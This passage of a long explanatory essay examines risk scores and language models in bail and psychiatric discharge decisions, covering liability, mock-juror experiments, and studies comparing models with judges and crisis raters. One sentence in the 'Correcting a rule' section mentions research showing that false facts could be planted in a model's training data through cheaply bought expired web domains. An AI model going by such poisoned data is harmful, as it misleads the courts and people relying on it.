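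This comparison covers all the defendants assigned to each judge, including those she detained, so it avoids the selective labels problem as long as the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. It suggests that the stricter judges' extra detentions did little for public safety. A judge could not have discovered this by reviewing her own cases, since each detention might have looked reasonable. Anwar and colleagues also found that judges often departed from the tool because they weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did. They found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed the tool more.

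An audit has to compare judges as well as look at the court's totals, as Kentucky's racial gap showed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges in Virginia who varied widely in how much they knew about risk assessment and how far they followed it. The court also has to link its decisions to later arrests and missed hearings. This takes months, and by then the people it wrongly detained have already been in jail. Anwar's team measured the differences between judges but did not test whether judges change their decisions after seeing the results.

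## Who answers for a decision made with a score

An audit covers a whole court or clinic, but after an assault or a death people want to know who was responsible for one decision. Suppose a judge releases a man before trial and the man stabs a stranger a week later, or a psychiatrist sends a patient home from an emergency department and the patient kills himself four days later. The judge and the psychiatrist had each seen a risk score, and may have followed a low one or overridden a high one.

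### The judge

The judge will probably not face a penalty for the mistake in either case. In the United States, people normally cannot sue a judge for damages over a decision she made in court. A prosecutor can usually ask a higher court to review a release, but that doesn't help once the stabbing has happened. The higher court would also consider whether the judge had lawful grounds at the time, and she could have had them even though she turned out to be wrong.

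The press and voters can still hold judges to account, since many American state judges have to win elections. A judge can defend her decision by pointing to a low score, such as 2 out of 6, as some Kentucky judges may have done with their state's recommendation. But if the score was 5 out of 6, the local paper can report that she ignored a warning. The Milwaukee district attorney faced that kind of criticism, though a few such cases do not show how often it happens.

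If the judge had jailed the man instead of releasing him, he could have appealed straight away. But he could not have proved that he would have behaved well if released, and newspapers would have had no crime to report.

### The psychiatrist

The dead patient's family can sue the psychiatrist. In both the United States and Germany, they would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused the harm (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The dispute is usually about the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. An American jury decides this after hearing experts each side has hired, while a German court relies mainly on an expert it appoints.

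Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, argue that European psychiatrists risk liability whether they follow a score or override it. If a psychiatrist followed a low score, the patient's family can say that she let a computer overrule a patient who was telling her he felt worse. If she overrode a high score, they can say that she ignored a warning. Her best defence either way is a note showing that she questioned the patient and had reasons for her conclusion. Madeira and colleagues propose that psychiatrists record their reasons in high-stakes cases whether or not they follow the score, but this is not yet a legal rule.

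The clinician may also have to explain herself to a professional regulator or, in some countries, at a coroner's inquest. *Mental health practitioners’ experiences and practices in making decisions about onward care*, a review of research on emergency departments, found that staff feared being blamed at an inquest. One complained that psychiatry is "the only specialty that isn’t allowed to have a death rate". This fear led staff to write longer notes, ask narrow questions that would produce a definite answer, and pass responsibility to other services.

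If the patient had attacked his former partner instead, she might have a claim too. In the Tarasoff case (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Other states have their own versions. A high violence score might help her argue that the psychiatrist should have known he was dangerous. But a score does not identify a likely victim, so it would be weak evidence unless the patient had also threatened her.

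### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the computer

Few real negligence cases have involved medical AI, so researchers have presented invented cases to members of the public. None of the experiments below concerns psychiatry, and Madeira and colleagues note that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

The closest to the discharge case is a study by Bernstein and colleagues, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. A radiologist missed something on a scan, and participants decided whether to side with the patient who sued. These are the percentages who did, from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025):

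| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 65.2% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist clearly more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that was right, but agreeing with one that was also wrong made no significant difference. If jurors treat psychiatrists the same way, overriding a high score would count heavily against a psychiatrist, while agreeing with a low one would give her little protection.

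Fewer participants sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. When the AI had also missed the problem, the share fell to 34.0% for the brain bleed and 56.4% for lung cancer. A psychiatrist who had dismissed a flag would want the jury to know how often flags are wrong. In the invented clinic at the start, 91% of flagged patients would not have attempted suicide. A jury that knew only that the patient had been flagged would probably think the flag was much more reliable than that.

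The number of times a radiologist reads a scan also affects how jurors judge him. In a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who contradicted the AI had breached his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

Another pair of experiments tested how people judge a doctor's choice of treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had chosen either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the hospital's AI system had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice. Tacconelli and colleagues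 repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

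In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.2 points whichever dose he chose, more than the 0.7 points he gained by choosing the standard dose. Three years later, it raised the rating by only 0.4 points among American participants. Tacconelli and colleagues still treat their study as a successful replication, since the overall pattern was the same. The effect may have shrunk because people had become less impressed by AI, or because the two samples differed in some other way.

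Participants in these two experiments judged a single cancer case without hearing opposing experts or discussing it with other jurors. Most real claims settle before trial, though Tobia and colleagues point out that both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### Following a score without believing it

A needless admission rarely causes a scandal, because nobody can show that the patient would have been safe at home. A suicide after discharge is hard to miss, and if the file contains a high score, anyone who reads it can see that the psychiatrist overrode the score.

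Many psychiatrists admit that fear of blame affects their decisions. Hassanally (2022), in *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry*, cites a survey from the north of England in which 21% reported admitting patients who could have been managed in the community. *Defensive medicine–related practices among child and adolescent psychiatrists in Türkiye* found that 41.4% practised defensively in some way, and it cites a British survey in which about three-quarters had done so within the past month. These figures are hard to compare because defensive practice ranges from an extra paragraph in the notes to an unnecessary hospital stay. The pressure also varies by country. Italian courts hold psychiatrists responsible for their patients' behaviour as well as their treatment, according to Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues (2023), in *Vox clamantis in deserto*.

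A psychiatrist under this pressure may follow a score that she thinks is worthless. Albright's model of how blame moves a judge's threshold applies to her too. Suppose she considers only her own interests, and admission would prevent a suicide. To find her threshold, divide the trouble a needless admission would cause her by the blame she expects if the patient kills himself at home. She admits him if she thinks his risk is above that threshold. If the trouble is 1, and the blame is 20 after a low score but 50 after a high one, her threshold is 5% for patients with low scores and 2% for those with high scores. If she thinks two patients each have a 3% risk, she will admit the one with the high score and discharge the other, even though the scores did not change her estimate of either patient's risk.

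The numbers in this example are invented, but participants whom Grgić-Hlača paid to agree with a program showed a similar effect. In a hospital's records, agreeing with the score to avoid blame would look the same as trusting it. Teaching the psychiatrist about the model's false positives would not help much, because she already doubts the score. Reducing the blame for a well-reasoned override would help more.

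Liability law could make the problem worse. Madeira and colleagues discuss a "reliance model", which would give clinicians some protection from claims if they reasonably follow a validated system, but warn that it could encourage them to rely on the system too much. At the other extreme, the law treats the AI as only a tool and the clinician stays fully liable. This could encourage defensive practice and leave her paying for faults in a system the hospital made her use.

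### Developers and the institutions that choose a tool

The family could also sue the company that made the model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into national law, extends strict liability to software. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. One wrong prediction would not be enough to prove a defect. If a company sells a suicide model and states that it misses half of all cases, the hospital should have expected some missed cases. The family would have a stronger claim if the model had misread the patient's records, or if the company had exaggerated its accuracy.

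Proving this requires information that the company controls, such as the weights that the makers of COMPAS kept secret. Under the revised directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove.

These rules do not cover a hospital that bought a sound model and used it carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but in 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still depend on each country's negligence law.

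Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, instead challenged the prison service that used the tools. He first complained in 2000 that nobody had shown its risk tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. His case eventually covered five tools, including a psychopathy checklist and the Static-99. Officials had considered the results of some of them when setting his security level, refusing him escorted trips outside and deciding whether to recommend parole.

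Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant keeping accurate records. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the duty also covered the results of risk assessment tools. The service had breached it because it had known since 2000 of concerns about the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners and had not investigated them, though it could have. It had to do that research if it wanted to keep using the tools. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, which would have been difficult because his own expert thought they probably had some cultural bias but could not say whether it was slight or profound.

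In Loomis, the Wisconsin court told judges that COMPAS had not been validated locally and left them to take that into account. The Canadian judges made the prison service responsible for checking its tools, which is more sensible. The service can follow thousands of prisoners and find out whether a tool overestimates risk for a whole group, which a parole officer cannot discover from one prisoner's file.

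Ewert himself gained little, however. Eighteen years after his first complaint, he won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but it did not overturn any decision about him. His constitutional claims failed for lack of proof. His equality claim required proof that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. His claim about liberty and security required proof that using the tools on them had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. The ruling also rests on the wording of a Canadian statute, so a prisoner elsewhere would need to find a similar duty in local law.

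### Moral crumple zones and the responsibility gap

A clinician can be easier to hold responsible than an institution, because her name is already in the notes and suing an institution can take decades. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system even if that person had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the blamed operator protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters.

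Psychiatrists expect similar treatment. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist imagined a colleague trusting a machine and losing a patient, and said, "It’s still the psychiatrist’s fault, you know."

Elish's idea fits a psychiatrist who has two minutes for each alert and no say in which model the hospital buys. It would not excuse a psychiatrist who had time to ask a patient about his plans but didn't. It fits judges less well, since they have wide discretion and nobody can sue them over their rulings. Some judges may use a score to deflect blame.

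Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for such a decision, a problem they call a responsibility gap. They argue that people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control. The developers of a complex learning system cannot foresee each of its outputs, the clinician cannot inspect how it reached them, and the system itself cannot be guilty of anything.

This argument is weak when applied to the PSA, whose points anyone can add up. It is more plausible for a model with 650 predictors, such as REACH VET 2.0, but people still chose the outcome it predicts, the threshold and the staff who respond to its flags. Madeira and colleagues would assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. The developer would answer for the model's design and claims about its accuracy, the hospital for testing it locally and training staff, and the clinician for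 her judgement of the patient. Madeira and colleagues think the main failure would probably be the hospital's if it made staff use an opaque suicide model without testing it on local patients.

Sharing responsibility this way is fairer to the psychiatrist, but it could be harder on the family, who may face several defendants blaming one another. In some cases no one will be to blame. If a psychiatrist correctly judges that each of 100 patients has a 3% chance of attempting suicide, and has good reason to send them all home, about three will make an attempt. A compensation fund could pay those patients or their families without anyone proving fault. But Madeira and colleagues warn that such a fund could weaken the incentive to prevent harm unless regulators enforced safety rules and the fund could recover money from careless developers and hospitals.

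## Whether a score or a language model could decide alone

If a judge or psychiatrist rarely improves on a risk score and mainly takes the blame when the score is wrong, a court or hospital might consider removing her from the decision.

Courts and clinics can remove people from a decision to varying degrees. A clinic could show a suicide flag to a psychiatrist and wait for her to act. It could automatically book the patient an urgent appointment and give the psychiatrist two days to cancel it. Or it could book the appointment and give her no way to cancel.

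These arrangements can be hard to tell apart in practice. A psychiatrist who has 60 bookings to review and no time to review them has left the decision to the software, whatever the clinic's policy is. Even a tool that officially only advises can be decisive, as the court recognised in the SCHUFA ruling. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement called "simulated judgments". A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can write and answer questions) helps produce the judge's opinion, while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. But a judge who receives a finished opinion refusing bail has to rewrite it to grant bail, so agreeing is less work.

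### Promoting software from adviser to judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that software should be able to earn the power to decide cases. He would treat it like a junior lawyer at a firm, whose drafts the partners review until they trust her enough to make her a partner. If judges nearly always accepted the software's draft opinions, experts would compare its work with that of, say, ten average judges in a blind test. The software would pass if it did at least as well as the average, since it would be replacing average judges.

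Volokh would measure the software's performance on questions of law by how persuasive its opinions are. The software would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion. He asks how experienced judges could call the software bad at judging if they kept agreeing with its opinions.

Persuasiveness is a poor test of whether a language model should decide bail, because a well-written opinion can make a wrong prediction convincing. For questions of fact, Volokh himself proposes using test cases in which the truth is known. A bail court would struggle to assemble a fair set of these because it can observe only how released defendants behave, which is known as the selective labels problem.

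Replacing every judge with software because it beats the average judge also removes the judges who are better than the software. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, this loss would have been small. Giving every decision to the software would have lowered the misconduct rate by about 2.4 percentage points. Keeping the better judges, who decided about a fifth of the cases, and replacing only the others would have lowered it by about 2.7 points. The court would also have needed years of outcomes to identify the better judges.

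### What people do besides override

The mid-Atlantic figures are the best evidence for replacing judges, but they come from one city. In Dane County, following either the PSA or the language model Llama 3 alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed.

A score's accuracy also often depends on work that people do. The Mass General Brigham model ranked patients better than clinicians did, but it used the patients' answers to those clinicians' questions. Kentucky's checklist relied on an interview with a pretrial officer.

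A supporter of replacement could reply that the interviewer need not make the decision. A nurse could ask the questions and software could combine the answers, which is roughly what worked best in the Vanderbilt study of screening questions and health records. This reply is good for questions on a standard form, but weaker when a patient mentions that he has given away his dog. No form would include a question about why he did that, but a psychiatrist who has to decide whether to send him home has a strong reason to ask.

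Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates often behave like simple formulas, but they do not advocate replacing the magistrates. They argue that people must be available when an algorithm is wrong, when a case is unusual or when the data contain mistakes, as criminal records often do. A person would not have to review every case, since a defendant whose score is too high could appeal to a judge. But a defendant whose score is too low has no reason to appeal, so a court that relied on appeals would need another way to find those errors.

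### Consistent decisions can be consistently wrong

Two magistrates in Harris County, Texas, reached the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time. A formula would treat identical records the same way. Language models also tend to agree with one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models disagreed with each other much less than people did, even when the models came from different families and received different prompts.

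Nobody knows the correct sentence for a crime, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) treats closeness to the judges' average sentence as a sign of accuracy. All the models deviated less from this average than the judges did, and the study concludes that properly prompted models may sentence more accurately.

That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months, while judges give 30 on average and typically vary by 8 months either way. Their average squared error is

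(30 − 24)² + 8² = 100

A model that always gave 30 months would have an error of 6², or 36. This is lower than the judges' error because the model's sentences would not vary randomly, but every defendant would still serve six months too long. A model that always gave 35 months would also pass the study's test, because it is only 5 months from the judges' average, but its error would be 11², or 121, which is higher than the judges'.

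Agreement among models also makes appeals less useful. A second judge may notice what the first missed, partly because the two think differently, but a second model that usually gives the same answers as the first would probably repeat its mistake.

### Correcting a rule that decides every case

A rule is easier to correct than the decisions of many judges. If a county finds that its tool overstates the risk of 22-year-olds, it can change one number, and the correction applies in every later case. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could test an AI arbitrator (a private judge for contract disputes) on cases where they had agreed on the correct results in advance.

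Outsiders can check such corrections only if they can see the rule. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, objects that companies will own the AI systems that courts use and can alter them in secret. He also expects the systems to repeat the racism in the decisions they learn from. His first objection applies much more to COMPAS than to the PSA, whose points are public. Language models add the risk of tampering. At a Harvard Law School panel, one speaker cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

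Letting a tool decide alone would also remove much of the evidence a court needs to find the tool's mistakes. The New York and mid-Atlantic comparisons depended on lenient judges who had released some high-risk people. If a tool detained everyone above its threshold, nobody would learn how those people would have behaved after release.

The court could release a few of the people the tool recommends detaining, chosen at random, to see how many misbehave. If it had 10,000 cases a year and the tool recommended detention in 16% of them, releasing 5% of that group would provide 80 outcomes. If 40% of the 80 misbehaved, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so a moderate error in the tool could take several years to detect. The court would also have to tell the other 1,520 people why they had not been chosen for release.

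### Language models compared with federal judges

Volokh was writing about software that did not yet exist. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how consistent the lower court's decision was with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o behaved more like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and changing the prompt did not make it behave like a judge.

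Their next experiment used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and a case that 61 federal judges had already decided. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, the question was which state's law should apply to a car accident. In some versions the court had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it had to apply a looser standard, which the experimenters took to favour the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that were legally correct:

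| Decision-maker | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

All these models date from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about four months before GPT-5, so a researcher who tested its models that spring could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested them in the autumn.

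Where the law sets a loose standard, a judge has some discretion and may depart from the expected answer to avoid an unjust result, so Posner and Saran do not conclude that the judges were careless. This defence fits the war crimes case better than the car accident case, where the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. In a 2026 lecture, Posner said that the judges in the second experiment had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's summary, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

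Judges often have to balance a legal rule against fairness in a particular case, and the models did less well at this. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o and two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people gave weight to both. If a court used one of these models, whoever wrote its instructions would settle many hard cases in advance, much as whoever sets the threshold does for a risk score.

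GPT-5's perfect result is also weak evidence of how well it would decide bail. A lawyer can work out which state's law applies from the facts and the legal rules, but legal reasoning can't establish whether a defendant will miss court.

Studies of written judgments show how much the result of Volokh's persuasion test would depend on who evaluates the opinions. Respondents in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) rated judgments by chatbots, particularly the 2024 model Claude 3, above human drafts on key dimensions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), by contrast, judges found "cardinal errors" in language models' answers to the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears disputes about public contracts. They remarked of one answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A second language model graded the answers very differently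 from the judges. A persuasion test would therefore need evaluators with the time and knowledge to check each opinion.

### A language model reading crisis chats

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a clinical rater in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from December 2023, and 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people aged up to 25. Four trained raters had assessed each transcript for 16 suicide risk factors, such as hopelessness and previous attempts. The researchers chose 25 users, all of them female, from each of four risk levels (low, moderate, high and very high).

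Mixtral rated the same 16 factors. In one version it received only the questions, and in another it also received example answers. These are the results at its least random setting:

| | Questions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very-high-risk users rated very high | 6% | 31% |
| High-risk users rated high | 5% | 48% |
| Users above low risk rated low | 51% | 8% |
| Low-risk users rated above low | 7% | 50% |

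Given only the questions, Mixtral classified the same users as high or very high risk in all 30 repetitions. But it rated about half of the users who were above low risk as low risk. A clinic that tested only the model's consistency would have approved it despite these dangerous errors.

The examples helped a lot, though Mixtral still placed most of the very-high-risk users at a lower level. A third version, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, produced some basic contradictions. In one case Mixtral wrote that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, then wrote that she had expressed no current suicidal ideation.

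Mixtral is a small, old model, so newer models may do better. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4, from 2023, detected 62% of suicide plans while clinicians detected 53%. But when GPT-4 predicted a plan, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 30% for clinicians.

The krisenchat study measured how closely Mixtral's assessments matched the raters', not what happened to the users later. If Mixtral had flagged a danger that all four raters missed, the study would have counted that as an error. The raters also agreed only weakly on who was at high risk. Mixtral was given conversations in which a counsellor had already gained the user's trust and asked the questions, so the study did not test whether software could do that.

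### Desert, consent and being heard

Even a perfect prediction would leave part of the decision open. A man who murders his business partner at 60 may be very unlikely to offend again, but few people would free him for that reason, because a sentence also reflects what he deserves. A psychiatrist may be certain that a drug would help a patient, but normally needs the patient's consent if the patient is competent to decide.

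Software could take some of these considerations into account. It could apply a minimum sentence for murder set by a legislature, or refuse to order treatment until the patient had agreed. But when considerations conflict and no rule ranks them, somebody has to choose how much a defendant's remorse or a patient's fear of hospital should count. The models that Katz and Zamir tested did not weigh law and justice together as people do.

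A court also owes a defendant reasons for its decision and a hearing before someone his arguments might persuade. Nothing he says at the hearing can change his PSA score. A language model could respond to his arguments, but Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are the real causes of its decisions.

The same doubt applies to judges. Posner himself describes a gap between how judges reach their decisions and how they justify them, and nobody could test Judge Horne's claim that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. Volokh adds that busy judges often issue one-line decisions, whereas software could write full reasons every time. Researchers could also rerun a model with one argument changed to see whether its decision changes, which they cannot do with a judge who has just decided a real case.

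So insincere reasons are not a good ground for preferring judges. It matters more whether a defendant can change the outcome. The brief video hearings in the mid-Atlantic city gave defendants little chance to do that, so having a human judge is not enough to satisfy a right to be heard.

Another argument is that a person should have to bear the weight of punishing someone. In a 2026 article about juries, Chakravarti argues that software can measure how uncertain it is, but jurors must also consider what kind of doubt they have and whether it calls for more discussion or an acquittal. They share responsibility for the verdict and for the possibility that they are wrong. The argument is persuasive for a finding of guilt, and probably for locking someone in a ward, but it has little force against software that selects which veterans a coordinator should phone. Posner said of a case that could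 go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..." He does not claim that the human would decide more accurately, and the argument does not show it.

### Where software might decide first

American law leaves little room for software to replace a judge. Volokh thinks the US Constitution assumes human judges, partly because it requires them to take an oath and receive a salary, so most federal judges could not be replaced without an amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The court was commenting in February 2026, after a trial judge told a newspaper that he had used AI as an aid in an election case. European data protection law is less strict, since Article 22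 lets a law authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards.

AI is more likely to begin by deciding private disputes than court cases. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI arbitration platform, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts could try AI in minor cases if everyone involved consents. He says he would have let a "judge-bot" rule on his own traffic ticket.

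Consent to a ruling by software means less when the person giving it is in jail. A man who can have a ruling from software now or from a judge on Monday may choose the software only because he wants to go home sooner. A patient facing involuntary admission has, by definition, not agreed to be admitted.

A court could instead let software release people but not detain them. Harris County already does something similar without software. Pretrial staff identify some defendants as eligible for release on a personal bond, and if a magistrate agrees, those defendants go home without a hearing. A tool could release everyone with a low score in the same way, though staff would still have to check a random sample of the automatic releases for data faults. A clinic could let a flag trigger a phone call but require a psychiatrist to approve an admission.

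Software could also review the judge's decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that a model trained on past cases could assess whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of precedent. More simply, a bail court could send a case to a second judge whenever the first one detained a person the tool would have released. In the mid-Atlantic city, a second judge would have reviewed about 100 of every 1,000 cases.
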